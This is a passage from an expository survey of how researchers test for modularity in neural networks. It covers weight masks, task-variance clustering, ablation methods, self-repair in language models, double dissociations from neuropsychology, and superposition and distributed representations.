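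Results for one ResNet-50 task, which combined "touching" with the number of shapes, show why the tests can give different results. Removing the weights for "touching" had the expected effect, but removing those for number did not. Lepori and colleagues suggest that a small, modular subnetwork handles "touching", while number is spread more widely. Their weight counts don't fit this explanation well, because in two of the three networks they trained, the mask for "touching" had at least eight times as many weights as the one for number. Alternatively, the network may be redundant, so that a few weights are enough to judge the number of shapes but many others can do it too.

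### Masks on random networks

Earlier research on pruning had shown that masks can find subnetworks that perform tasks even in networks with random weights. A mask might therefore create a function instead of revealing one, in which case the subnetworks for addition or "inside" would not be evidence of what training had produced.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the mask had created a new function by masking only half of the layers in a trained network. If it had, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. In almost every case, accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was a large feedforward network trained on the two sums, although a smaller version behaved like the rest.

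Lepori and colleagues trained masks on random networks and found subnetworks that performed one sub-task and not the other, so the objection is correct about that test. However, removing these subnetworks had a different effect than it did in trained networks. In random ResNet-50s, accuracy fell to chance on both sub-tasks. In random BERT-Smalls, accuracy was often higher on the sub-task that the removal should have impaired than on the other.

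This is a good answer for the results that pass the removal test, but three of the six ResNet-50 results did not differ significantly from those for random networks. The comparison may also favour the trained networks, because the team tried 24 combinations of masking settings on each trained network, kept the one with the strongest removal effect on validation data, and reused those settings for the random networks.

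### Clusters in networks with many tasks

Masks need a separate training run for every task. Task variance takes much less compute, and neuroscientists have used it to study recurrent networks that perform many tasks. In the experiment that introduced the measure, networks of 256 recurrent units learned 20 laboratory tasks together, such as responding towards a stimulus, responding away from it, or remembering it through a delay. The researchers computed each unit's variance on every task, divided it by the unit's highest variance on any task, and used k-means to group units with similar profiles.

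Most clusters served several related tasks. One specialized in the tasks that required a response away from the stimulus, and another served both decisions and comparisons from memory. In two of the tasks, the network had to base its decision on one type of stimulus and ignore the other. Removing the units active in only one of these tasks made the network fail at that task but did not affect its performance on the other decision tasks. Removing the units active in both impaired its performance on all the decision tasks.

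These networks reused parts across tasks. This doesn't contradict the double-addition result, because all 20 tasks used the same stimulus inputs and response outputs, with an extra input to indicate the task. The clusters fit the conclusion that networks share parts when tasks have the same inputs and outputs, but they don't show that a network would reuse a part for data arriving at different inputs.

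The number of clusters also depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies, which is unrelated to the tasks. The researchers trained 256 more networks with different settings, and this one mattered most. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or a smoothed version of it had over five clusters. About 80% of those with functions that level off at high inputs had two, the fewest the algorithm could return, so they may have had no real clusters. A network whose units look mixed may still have a division of labour, because tasks can separate along directions that combine many units, as Saha and colleagues found in similar networks.

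Training order also affected specialization. When networks learned the tasks one after another, with a penalty for changing weights important to earlier tasks, more units took part in both of the tasks that required ignoring a stimulus. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks resembled these mixed networks more than the clearly divided ones.

Later studies have adapted the measure. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* calculates variance separately for each period of a task, because taking in a stimulus and remembering it are different computations. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies task variance to networks trained on five choice tasks, and reports that the networks consistently had one cluster active in every task and others specialized for one or two.

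### Modules in language models

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to group a language model's units and its prompts at the same time, because such a model has no short list of tasks. They studied three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 8,400 prompts divided equally among coding, mathematics, linguistics, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They used 7,000 prompts to find the modules and the rest for testing.

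For each MLP unit and prompt, they averaged the size of the unit's activation over the prompt's tokens. They then rescaled each unit's values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each module consists of a group of units and a group of prompts, and the algorithm looks for the division with the highest score:

score = average activation inside the modules × balance of module sizes

The second term prevents a division into one enormous module and several tiny ones. The algorithm moves each unit to the module where it raises the score most, does the same for each prompt, and repeats until no unit or prompt moves.

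With ten modules in the largest model, units were on average 0.70 standard deviations more active than usual on their own module's prompts. The best of five standard clustering methods reached 0.64. The algorithm could find some pattern even in independent random numbers, but a rough calculation puts the average for those below 0.15, so the pattern is not just noise.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the modules carry information about the type of prompt. A simple classifier given only the average activation of each of the ten modules identified the category of 75% of new prompts, compared with 14% for guessing. The same classifier reached 73% with modules from the best standard clustering method, so most of this success does not depend on the new algorithm. The comparison included only clustering methods, so it does not show how well random groups of units would do.

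To label the modules, the team gave another language model the prompts that activated each one most. The labels included algorithmic programming, mathematics and creative writing. In the 3-billion-parameter model, units for information retrieval were concentrated in the first few layers, while those for programming were most common in layer 23. In an example with five modules, the labels included "Short, Direct Queries" and prompts in languages other than English. These two labels describe what the prompts look like rather than a task the model performs.

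The method can't fully justify the word "decoupled" in the paper's title, because the algorithm must put every unit in exactly one module. The modules therefore can't overlap, even if the functions do. Yu and colleagues note that earlier studies without this rule found considerable overlap between the units for different functions. They take a unit's module to indicate its primary function and allow that the unit may have others.

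### Information that nothing uses

High activation and successful probing show that information is present, but they don't show that the network uses it. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, ReLU(x₁), to the eight-weight network and set both its outgoing weights to zero. A probe could read any positive value of x₁ perfectly from this unit, but removing the unit would never change the outputs.

This is a serious problem for claims about what the Qwen2.5 modules do, because Yu and colleagues report no ablation test. The units in these modules may be active on programming prompts without helping the model write programs. Rescaling the activations makes the problem worse, because a unit that barely affects the output then counts as much as one that affects it greatly.

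Measures of activity can be defended as a way to find candidates, which researchers can then test by removing them. In the experiment with 20 tasks, removing the clusters had largely selective effects. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the evidence for specialization depend on an intervention. Measures of activity can also miss parts that matter. A unit that only signals which task to perform has no task variance within any one task, so the clusters in that experiment excluded such units.

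### Who chooses the tasks

Lepori and colleagues note that their method is limited because the researcher has to name the sub-tasks in advance. For example, researchers find a mask for addition only if they look for one. If a network divides a problem in a way nobody has thought of, researchers may miss its modules or mistake them for a tangle. Similarly, a tap with separate hot and cold handles looks badly designed to someone who tests it only for flow and temperature, because each handle changes both.

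The choice of tasks limits which modules researchers can find, but it doesn't guarantee that the network contains them. Lepori and colleagues picked sensible sub-tasks, and half of their removal tests still failed to show a significant difference.

Yu and colleagues' method forms its modules without a list of tasks, but they still chose the prompts. They selected these from seven categories and left out any that fitted more than one. Leaving those out probably made the categories easier to separate than in ordinary use, where a user might ask for a translated contract or an explanation of some code. They also chose the number of modules. Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether they asked for 10, 15 or 20, which is some evidence that these groups don't depend on that number. Repeating the analysis with prompts that mix categories would be a harder test.

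## Causal separability: what changes when a part is altered

A part of a network can be active during a task without contributing to it, so researchers have to change the part to find out what it does. People who study causation have their own notion of modularity, which is about changes of this kind.

### Changing one mechanism at a time

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a system with one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and some random noise. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, review this framework, known as structural causal models. If the noise terms are independent and no variable is indirectly its own cause, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable:

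p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁ | Pa₁) × … × p(x_N | Pa_N)

Here Paᵢ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of xᵢ. For a lawn with a sprinkler that reacts to the weather, the formula becomes

p(rain, sprinkler, wet) = p(rain) × p(sprinkler | rain) × p(wet | rain, sprinkler)

If someone switches the sprinkler on by hand, the weather no longer controls it, so the middle factor drops out of the formula and the other two stay the same. Modularity in the causal sense means that one mechanism can change while the others keep working. Without it, the formula could not predict the effect of switching on the sprinkler, because the switch might also change how rain wets the grass.

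Assuming the causal Markov condition lets us split the probability in this way. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that anyone who thinks we can use causes to manipulate their effects is committed to this condition. Their argument relies on modularity. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) objects that the argument is invalid and supports only a weaker conclusion.

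In *Modularity* (2001), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that causes are always modular. Her example is a toaster in which one lever both opens the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. Bolts fix the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster is intact. Although someone could remove the bolts, Cartwright argues that they are not one of the causes at work inside the toaster but the reason it has the causal laws it has. She adds that if causation required modularity, nobody could build a bomb that is impossible to defuse. In her view, people who insist on modularity may be confusing a convenient test for causation with part of what causation is.

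Cartwright's objection has little force against the units of a feedforward network, because software can overwrite any activation. In the eight-weight network, setting the first hidden unit, h₁, to zero replaces one equation and leaves the other three unchanged. The same holds for every unit of every feedforward network, trained or untrained, so modularity in this sense doesn't distinguish one network from another. It also doesn't make the network's jobs separable, since losing h₁ spoils both outputs even though their equations are intact. Her toaster is a good model of these jobs. Two jobs can depend on one unit, as the rack and the circuit depend on one lever, and then no change to that unit will affect only one of them.

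### A condition on functions

A useful definition of causal separability must include functions as well as equations. Suppose a network performs two tasks, and we measure how many percentage points its accuracy on each task drops when we remove a part.

| | Points lost on task 1 | Points lost on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove part A | 30 | 2 |
| Remove part B | 1 | 25 |

The parts are separable to the extent that the large losses lie on the diagonal. This table shows nearly ideal separation. It also shows a double dissociation, since damage to A impairs only task 1 and damage to B impairs only task 2.

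But the table contains only single removals, and parts can depend on each other in ways that single removals miss. We can check for this by removing both parts and calculating an interaction term for each task:

interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B

If the parts contribute independently, the losses add up and the interaction is zero. The next table gives three possibilities for a single task.

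| How A and B are related | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 15 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| Duplicate detectors | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A chain, in which B uses only what A supplies | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |

Suppose A and B are duplicate parts that both detect wheels, and a network recognizes cars with 90% accuracy if at least one of them is working. With neither, it guesses and gets 50%. A researcher who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither detector matters. Treating the pair as a single part and removing it would lower accuracy by 40 points, so the conclusion depends on how the researcher divides the network into parts.

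Checking pairs of parts may not be enough either. If a network has three copies of the detector, removing any two causes no loss, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The 40-point loss appears only when all three are removed.

Parts can have zero interaction and still share functions. In the eight-weight network, removing h₁ lowers the first output by 4, removing h₂ lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 6. The effects on the second output also add up, yet each unit affects both outputs. Testing for interactions and testing for separate effects therefore detect different failures, and parts should pass both tests before being called separable.

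The interaction also depends on what we measure. Suppose each wheel detector adds 2 to a score, and the network recognizes the car whenever the score is above 1. Removing one detector lowers the score by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, so the interaction is zero for the score but 40 for accuracy. Both numbers are correct, so anyone claiming that two parts interact has to name the measure.

Neuroscientists have used the same comparison to find redundancy in brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neurons in both halves of the brain were active while the mice prepared. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to its normal pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended.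 Apparently, each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side at a time could not have shown this.

### Second derivatives and information flow

Removing every pair of units in a large network would take too long, so a cheaper measure is attractive. The engineer Hod Lipson suggested in 2007 that we ask how much a system's performance depends on one part, and then how much that dependence changes with other parts. In calculus, these are a first and a second derivative. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, turned the suggestion into a score for two hidden units *i* and *j*:

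| average over inputs of ∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ |

where *L* is the network's error and the bars mean that the sign is ignored. For small changes, this is the interaction term divided by the sizes of the two changes.

The score fails on both of the examples above. A tiny change to either wheel detector doesn't affect whether the network recognizes the car, so the second derivative of the network's accuracy is zero, even though the interaction is 40. In the eight-weight network, suppose the error is the squared error summed over both outputs. The second derivative for the two hidden units is 2 for the first output and −2 for the second, so the score is zero, as it would be for unrelated units. Calculating the score separately for each task would fix the second failure but not the first, because a derivative describes only small changes and an ablation is usually a large one.

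Another approach asks how much information one part sends to another. Mutual information, which measures how many bits two variables share, is not enough for this. If an input is 0 or 1 equally often and parts B and C each copy it, they share one bit even if no signal passes between them. But we can break the link by setting B at random, to values it normally takes, regardless of the input. The flow of information from B to C is then

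Σ p(b) p(c | do(b)) log₂ [ p(c | do(b)) / p*(c) ]

where do(b) means that the experimenter sets B to b, and p*(c) is how often C has the value c over all these interventions. If both parts copy the input, C ignores the changes to B and the flow is zero. If C copies B, the flow is one bit.

In principle, one could look for modules by finding the partition with the least flow between its groups. Unlike weight size, flow accounts for biases and dead units, and it doesn't change when a unit's weights are rescaled. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle, because each candidate partition needs its own interventions. Flow also measures communication rather than function. For example, the duplicate wheel detectors send each other nothing, but the effect of removing one depends entirely on the other.

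### From double dissociations to modules

For decades, neuropsychologists have inferred the parts of the mind from what patients with brain injuries can and cannot do, although they cannot choose which parts of a patient's brain to remove. If a patient can do one task but not another, the tasks may still rely on the same system, since one may be harder. For example, someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run, even though both use the same knee.

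Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed in 1955 that two patients with opposite impairments would be better evidence. *Double Dissociation* (Martin Davies, 2010) gives the example of two patients, HM and KF. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned pairs of words normally. Psychologists had thought that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory, but KF's case made that hard to believe.

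Opposite impairments do not always show that two tasks depend on separate systems. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed in 1988 that different amounts of damage to a single system can produce them. If task 1 survives light damage but collapses under heavy damage, while task 2 declines steadily, then light damage impairs task 2 more and heavy damage impairs task 1 more.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
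|---|---|---|
| Patient A, light damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, heavy damage | 10% | 30% |

Patient A may do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B the reverse, even though A outperforms B on both tasks. For a double dissociation, Shallice therefore also required that each patient outperform the other on one of the tasks. A single system cannot produce that pattern if less damage never makes performance worse.

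Even this stricter pattern can be explained without separate modules for the two tasks. Both tasks might use the same two components but put different demands on them. Shallice also pointed out that two patients who are blind in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation, but it would be odd to say that each patch of the visual field has its own module. Davies concludes that double dissociations support modules by making one explanation better than its rivals, as evidence ordinarily does. He doesn't consider them proof, and he doubts that neuropsychologists ever relied on them as proof.

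In 1988 Shallice still knew of no convincing case of a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, supplied an apparent counterexample, using a network he had developed with Shallice. It reads words aloud by turning spelling into meaning and meaning into sound. Its vocabulary is 40 words, half concrete (such as "tart") and half abstract (such as "tact"), and the concrete words have more features of meaning. Spelling reaches the meaning units through a layer of hidden units. A separate group of "clean-up" units exchanges signals with the meaning units, which pulls a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one.

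Before damage, the network read every word correctly. The table gives the average loss after removing random connections in one of two places.

| Connections removed | Points lost on concrete words | Points lost on abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from spelling to the hidden units | 47 | 75 |
| 70% of those from meaning to the clean-up units | 72 | 57 |

The two damaged networks meet Shallice's stricter requirement, because each outperforms the other on one type of word. But neither set of connections is devoted to concrete or abstract words. Concrete words have many features, so they get more help from the clean-up units. Damage to the route from spelling therefore impairs them less than abstract words, while damage to the clean-up connections impairs them more.

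Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two sites contribute differently to the two types of word, so someone could call them modules. This is a fair point about the wiring, but damaging either site lowers performance on both types of word by more than 45 points. The network therefore shows a double dissociation with very little causal separability. The patients who inspired the model also made errors on both types of word. One read 67% of concrete and 13% of abstract words, and another read 36% of concrete and 55% of abstract words.

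Bullinaria is also concerned about small networks, where a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module, and removing it can produce a dissociation in either direction by chance. In his experiments with Nick Chater on networks with one hidden layer, such double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew, but avoiding them could take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required. Plaut's network had only ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer. However, Bullinaria also reports that a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones can arise in a distributed network without modules. Even by his own account, then, a double dissociation does not establish that a network has modules.

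In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) removed the hidden and clean-up layers, connecting spelling units directly to meaning units and the meaning units to each other. They trained ten versions of this network, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed 10% to 80% of one set of connections. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but in some copies it hurt concrete words more. Damage to the connections among meaning units disproportionately hurt only concrete words.

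They count the mixed results as a double dissociation because neuropsychologists need only one patient of each kind. That standard is easy to meet, since if a hundred damaged networks vary at random around an average, some are likely to show the opposite impairment by chance. The result is better evidence against relying on single cases, as Plaut also concluded. The same amount of damage in the same place can produce opposite impairments, so an experimenter who ablates part of a language model should compare the result with many random ablations of the same size. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general way to uncover cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged alongside other evidence.

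### What to put in place of a part

An experimenter can damage a network far more precisely than an injury damages a brain, but must first decide what "removing" a part means. Experimenters usually replace the part's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input (resampling), and these replacements can have very different effects.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put all three on one scale in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They gave language models pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. A dose of 1 leaves a unit's activation at its normal value for the statement, a dose of −1 sets it to its value for the paired statement, and a dose of 0 sets it halfway between, where it favours neither answer. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 for a true statement, 1 for its false pair, and 2.5 on average over the whole dataset.

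| What replaces the activation | Activation | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The halfway value | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The dataset average | 2.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| The partner's value | 1 or 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

In this example, zero ablation pushes the unit's signal strongly towards "false" instead of removing it. This damages the model's answer to the true statement and strengthens its answer to the false one. An experimenter who treated recognizing truths and recognizing falsehoods as two tasks would find that the unit matters for only one of them, although it carries information for both. A table of parts against tasks can therefore look diagonal because of the ablation method. Mean ablation has the same problem to a lesser degree here, and resampling has it whenever the substitute input resembles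 one of the statements more than the other.

Zero ablation can also disturb the rest of a transformer through normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model uses it. Removing a part usually makes the stream smaller, so normalization enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one attention head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. Normalization enlarged the rest of the stream on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

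They also give a formula for what this does to the logit, the score a model assigns to a possible next token. If the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and normalization enlarges the rest by 2%, the change is

0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31

The head contributes 0.5 but appears to contribute only 0.31. If the enlargement were 6%, the logit would rise by 0.07, and removing a helpful head would seem to improve the model. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases with zero ablation.

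The best substitute depends on the question. Resampling keeps activations realistic and suits testing whether a part carries a particular piece of information, provided the input that supplies the new activation differs from the original in that information and little else. The mean is reasonable for testing whether a part does anything specific to the input. Zero is easiest to justify when the part is often zero anyway, as many ReLU units are. If two parts look separable under only one of these methods, the result is probably an artifact of the method.

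### Self-repair

Normalization is one cause of a wider phenomenon called self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This occurred in models trained without dropout, so it can't be explained by dropout forcing the network to cope with missing parts. They also found that ablating a layer affected only a few later layers, so the layers were fairly loosely coupled despite this compensation.

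Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by ablating a head and comparing the change in its direct effect (what its own output adds to the correct token's logit) with the change in the logit itself. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Normalization accounted for perhaps 30% of it. Some of the rest came from small sets of MLP units that normally cancel part of what earlier components write.

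*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports compensation in Pythia-410M even when the heads remain active but their weights are stored at very low precision. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, compensation restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from increased contributions by other heads and MLP layers.

The best-known case, which resembles the duplicate wheel detectors, is in the small version of GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three heads called name movers help write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name normally leads the other by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added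 together.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any measure that tests one component at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore removes a chosen set of heads first, then ranks the others by how much more their removal matters afterwards. This increase includes every interaction between a head and the removed set, so it would also reveal the third of three duplicate detectors. The ranking identified the eight backups with a score of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score was about 0.40 when other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the original three. The main limitation is that the researcher has to know which heads to remove first.

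Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two MLP units that carried just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then varied the dose given to these units and measured what later components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution followed a roughly straight line:

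contribution = own part + slope × dose

Of these components, 52 had a negative slope, which means they always push against the main units, but less when the signal is weaker. On this account, ablating the main units removes what these counterweights were pushing against, so they push less and the result looks like repair. The proportion of counterweights doesn't generalize to whole networks, because Ahmad and colleagues picked components that write words related to truth. The linear relationship also holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

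The two accounts may be compatible. A component with an own part of 2 and a slope of −2 contributes nothing at the normal dose of 1 and contributes 2 when the signal is gone. Gong and colleagues could correctly describe it as dormant, and Ahmad and colleagues as a constant counterweight.

Self-repair affects how we should interpret ablation results. Neuropsychologists usually assume that damage can remove components but not add new ones. A network with fixed weights meets this assumption exactly, since every equation outside the ablated part stays the same. But the remaining components receive different inputs and so contribute differently. A small drop in performance after an ablation might mean that the part is unimportant, or that other parts compensated for it. Removing suspected backups together with the part can distinguish these possibilities.

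### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a large and selective loss does not show what a part was doing. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, meaning that changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, meaning the operation the part performs. In their example, temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but singing recovers after the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits that produce the song, so its effect depends partly on those circuits.

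Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a part's role by stating the operation it is supposed to perform and predicting which later quantities should change when the part is altered, how they should change, and which should not. Suppose that setting an attention head to zero makes a language model use the wrong verb after plural subjects. The head might pass the information that the subject is plural to later layers, or it might only keep the residual stream at its usual size. An experimenter could replace the head's output with its output on the same sentence with a singular subject. If the head passes on whether the subject is singular or plural, the singular verb should now be more probable than the plural one. If the head only affects the size of the stream, the substitution should change very little, because the two outputs are about equally large.

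## Distributed representation and the choice of parts

An experimenter who replaces an attention head's output assumes that the head is a sensible part to test. But single heads and units may be the wrong parts if the network spreads each piece of information over many of them.

### Patterns over shared units

The simplest way to store knowledge in a network is to give each thing its own unit, with one unit for chimpanzees and another for gorillas, for example. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

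Because the patterns share units, what a network learns about one thing carries over to similar things. Suppose units 1 and 2 are active for chimpanzees and units 1 and 3 for gorillas, and the network's score for whether an animal likes onions is the sum of the weights from the active units. All the weights start at zero. Learning that chimpanzees like onions raises the weights from units 1 and 2 to 0.5 each, which gives chimpanzees a score of 1 and gorillas a score of 0.5. If the network then learns that gorillas don't like onions, lowering the weights from units 1 and 3 by 0.25 corrects the gorillas' score to 0 but also lowers the chimpanzees' score to 0.75.

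Hinton and colleagues, who use the same animals as an example, consider this spread helpful when the things are similar and call it interference when they are unrelated. For someone trying to edit a single fact, both cases show a lack of causal separability.

They thought distributed representation was compatible with modules, and expected a brain or network to have different modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. One reason to separate them is that two patterns are hard to keep apart if they occupy the same units at the same time. To represent chimpanzees liking onions, a network could use one group of units for whoever does the liking and another for what they like.

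Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the term covers two strategies with very different properties. In composition, separate features such as colour and shape combine to represent an object. In superposition, unrelated items share units so that the network can store more of them. Four colours and four shapes make 16 coloured shapes, which a network of on-off units could represent in any of these ways:

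| Code | Units needed | Effect of losing one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Local: one unit per coloured shape | 16 | One object disappears |
| Composition: one unit per colour and one per shape | 8 | One colour or one shape disappears |
| Superposition: an arbitrary pattern for each object | 4 | Eight objects turn into other objects |

The compositional code is distributed, but its colour units and shape units form two clear functional modules. The four-unit code has no such groups, so whether distribution prevents modules depends on the kind of distribution.

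### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a different complaint, arguing that distributed representations lack the parts that thought requires. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. They explained it by supposing that the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different arrangement. Spreading a thought over many units does not supply such symbols, because a piece of the resulting pattern need not mean anything.

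Giving each unit a meaning doesn't ensure that a network can represent which parts go together. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" with units for John as agent, Bill as agent, Mary as patient, Sally as patient, loving and hating. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would activate the same units. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could at best be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

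The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network can bind each word to its role by multiplying a pattern for the word by a pattern for the role, then adding up the results. If the role patterns are (1, 0) for agents and (0, 1) for patients, the first half of the units holds the agent and the second half holds the patient. If the role patterns are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), every unit mixes the two, but adding the second half of the activations to the first and multiplying by 0.71 still recovers the agent's pattern, up to rounding. A network can therefore have constituents that are not groups of units.

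Other replies targeted the argument itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Chalmers's objection that the argument would rule out systematic thought in any neural network, including the brain. Other critics pointed out that a symbolic program can have rules for handling "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, answer that a symbolic system needs extra rules to be unsystematic, whereas a network needs special design to guarantee systematicity. They add that systematic behaviour alone would not meet the challenge, which is to explain why the behaviour is systematic. This seems right, and finding separable constituents inside a trained network would be one way to begin such an explanation.

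### Superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reviews evidence that such units are common, including a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which units in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain many of these cases by supposing that networks represent more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout) than they have units. The researchers trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer hidden units and then restore it. With 20 features and five hidden units, the networks kept only the five most important features when all the features were usually active. When each feature was rarely active, they stored more than five, along directions that were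 not all at right angles to one another.

The simplest case has two features and one hidden unit:

- h = x₁ − x₂
- y₁ = ReLU(h)
- y₂ = ReLU(−h)

If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 0.6, they are 0 and 0.6. The network makes mistakes only when both features are active. For instance, inputs of 0.8 and 0.6 give outputs of 0.2 and 0. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, both are active on about one input in 400.

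Superposition is a serious obstacle to separating features. If two features share a single hidden unit, removing the unit destroys both, and with only one dimension there is no other direction to remove instead. A module for a whole task is still possible, because the features in superposition may all serve the same task. If a second pair of features, used for another task, shared a second hidden unit, each unit would be polysemantic but would also be a module for its task.

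### Rotating a hidden layer

Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. A network with no ReLU can copy its two inputs to its two outputs through two hidden units. In the simplest version, four weights of 1 connect x₁ to h₁ to y₁ and x₂ to h₂ to y₂, and all other weights are 0. The two channels share no connections, so splitting the network into these channels gives an n-cut of 0.

Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and undo the rotation at the output:

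- h₁ = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂
- h₂ = −0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂
- y₁ = 0.71h₁ − 0.71h₂
- y₂ = 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂

The outputs still equal the inputs, but all eight possible connections now have a strength of 0.71. Half of each old group's connection strength now goes to the other group, so the n-cut is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and no other division into two groups has a lower n-cut. The same thing happens to components that communicate through a rotated residual stream. The table shows the outputs after various ablations when the inputs are 3 and 1.

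| What the experimenter removes | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Hidden unit 1 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| The direction in which both units rise together | 1, −1 | 3, 0 |
| The direction in which one rises as the other falls | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |

After the rotation, each output has its own removable direction but no unit of its own, as in the eight-weight network. Olah calls this a trivial kind of distributed representation because the geometry of the activations doesn't change. But measures of modularity based on units give opposite results for the original and rotated networks.

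With ReLU, such a rotation usually changes the network's outputs. For inputs 3 and 1, the second hidden unit of the rotated network has an activation of −1.41. ReLU would set it to zero, and the outputs would become 2 and 2 instead of 3 and 1. Because ReLU acts on each unit separately, it makes the units' axes special, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. The units can still be reordered or rescaled without changing the outputs.

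But ReLU blocks a rotation only to the extent that units switch off. Adding 10 to both hidden units would keep them positive for small inputs, so ReLU would have no effect, and subtracting 14.14 from the second output would restore the original function. Elhage and colleagues also point out that features need not align with units even where the units' axes are special.

### Modules made of directions

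If modules can be sets of directions, researchers need a way to find those directions in trained networks. Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activations by a matrix *Q*, which gives each activation pattern a new set of coordinates. They then divide the coordinates into a block for task A, a block for task B, and a residual block for everything else. They compare three kinds of *Q*:

- **A permutation** only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units.
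- **An orthogonal matrix** rotates the activations, so each block is a subspace at right angles to the others.
- **An invertible matrix** can also stretch and skew the activations, so the subspaces can meet at other angles. A limit on how unevenly it stretches them keeps it from greatly magnifying faint signals.

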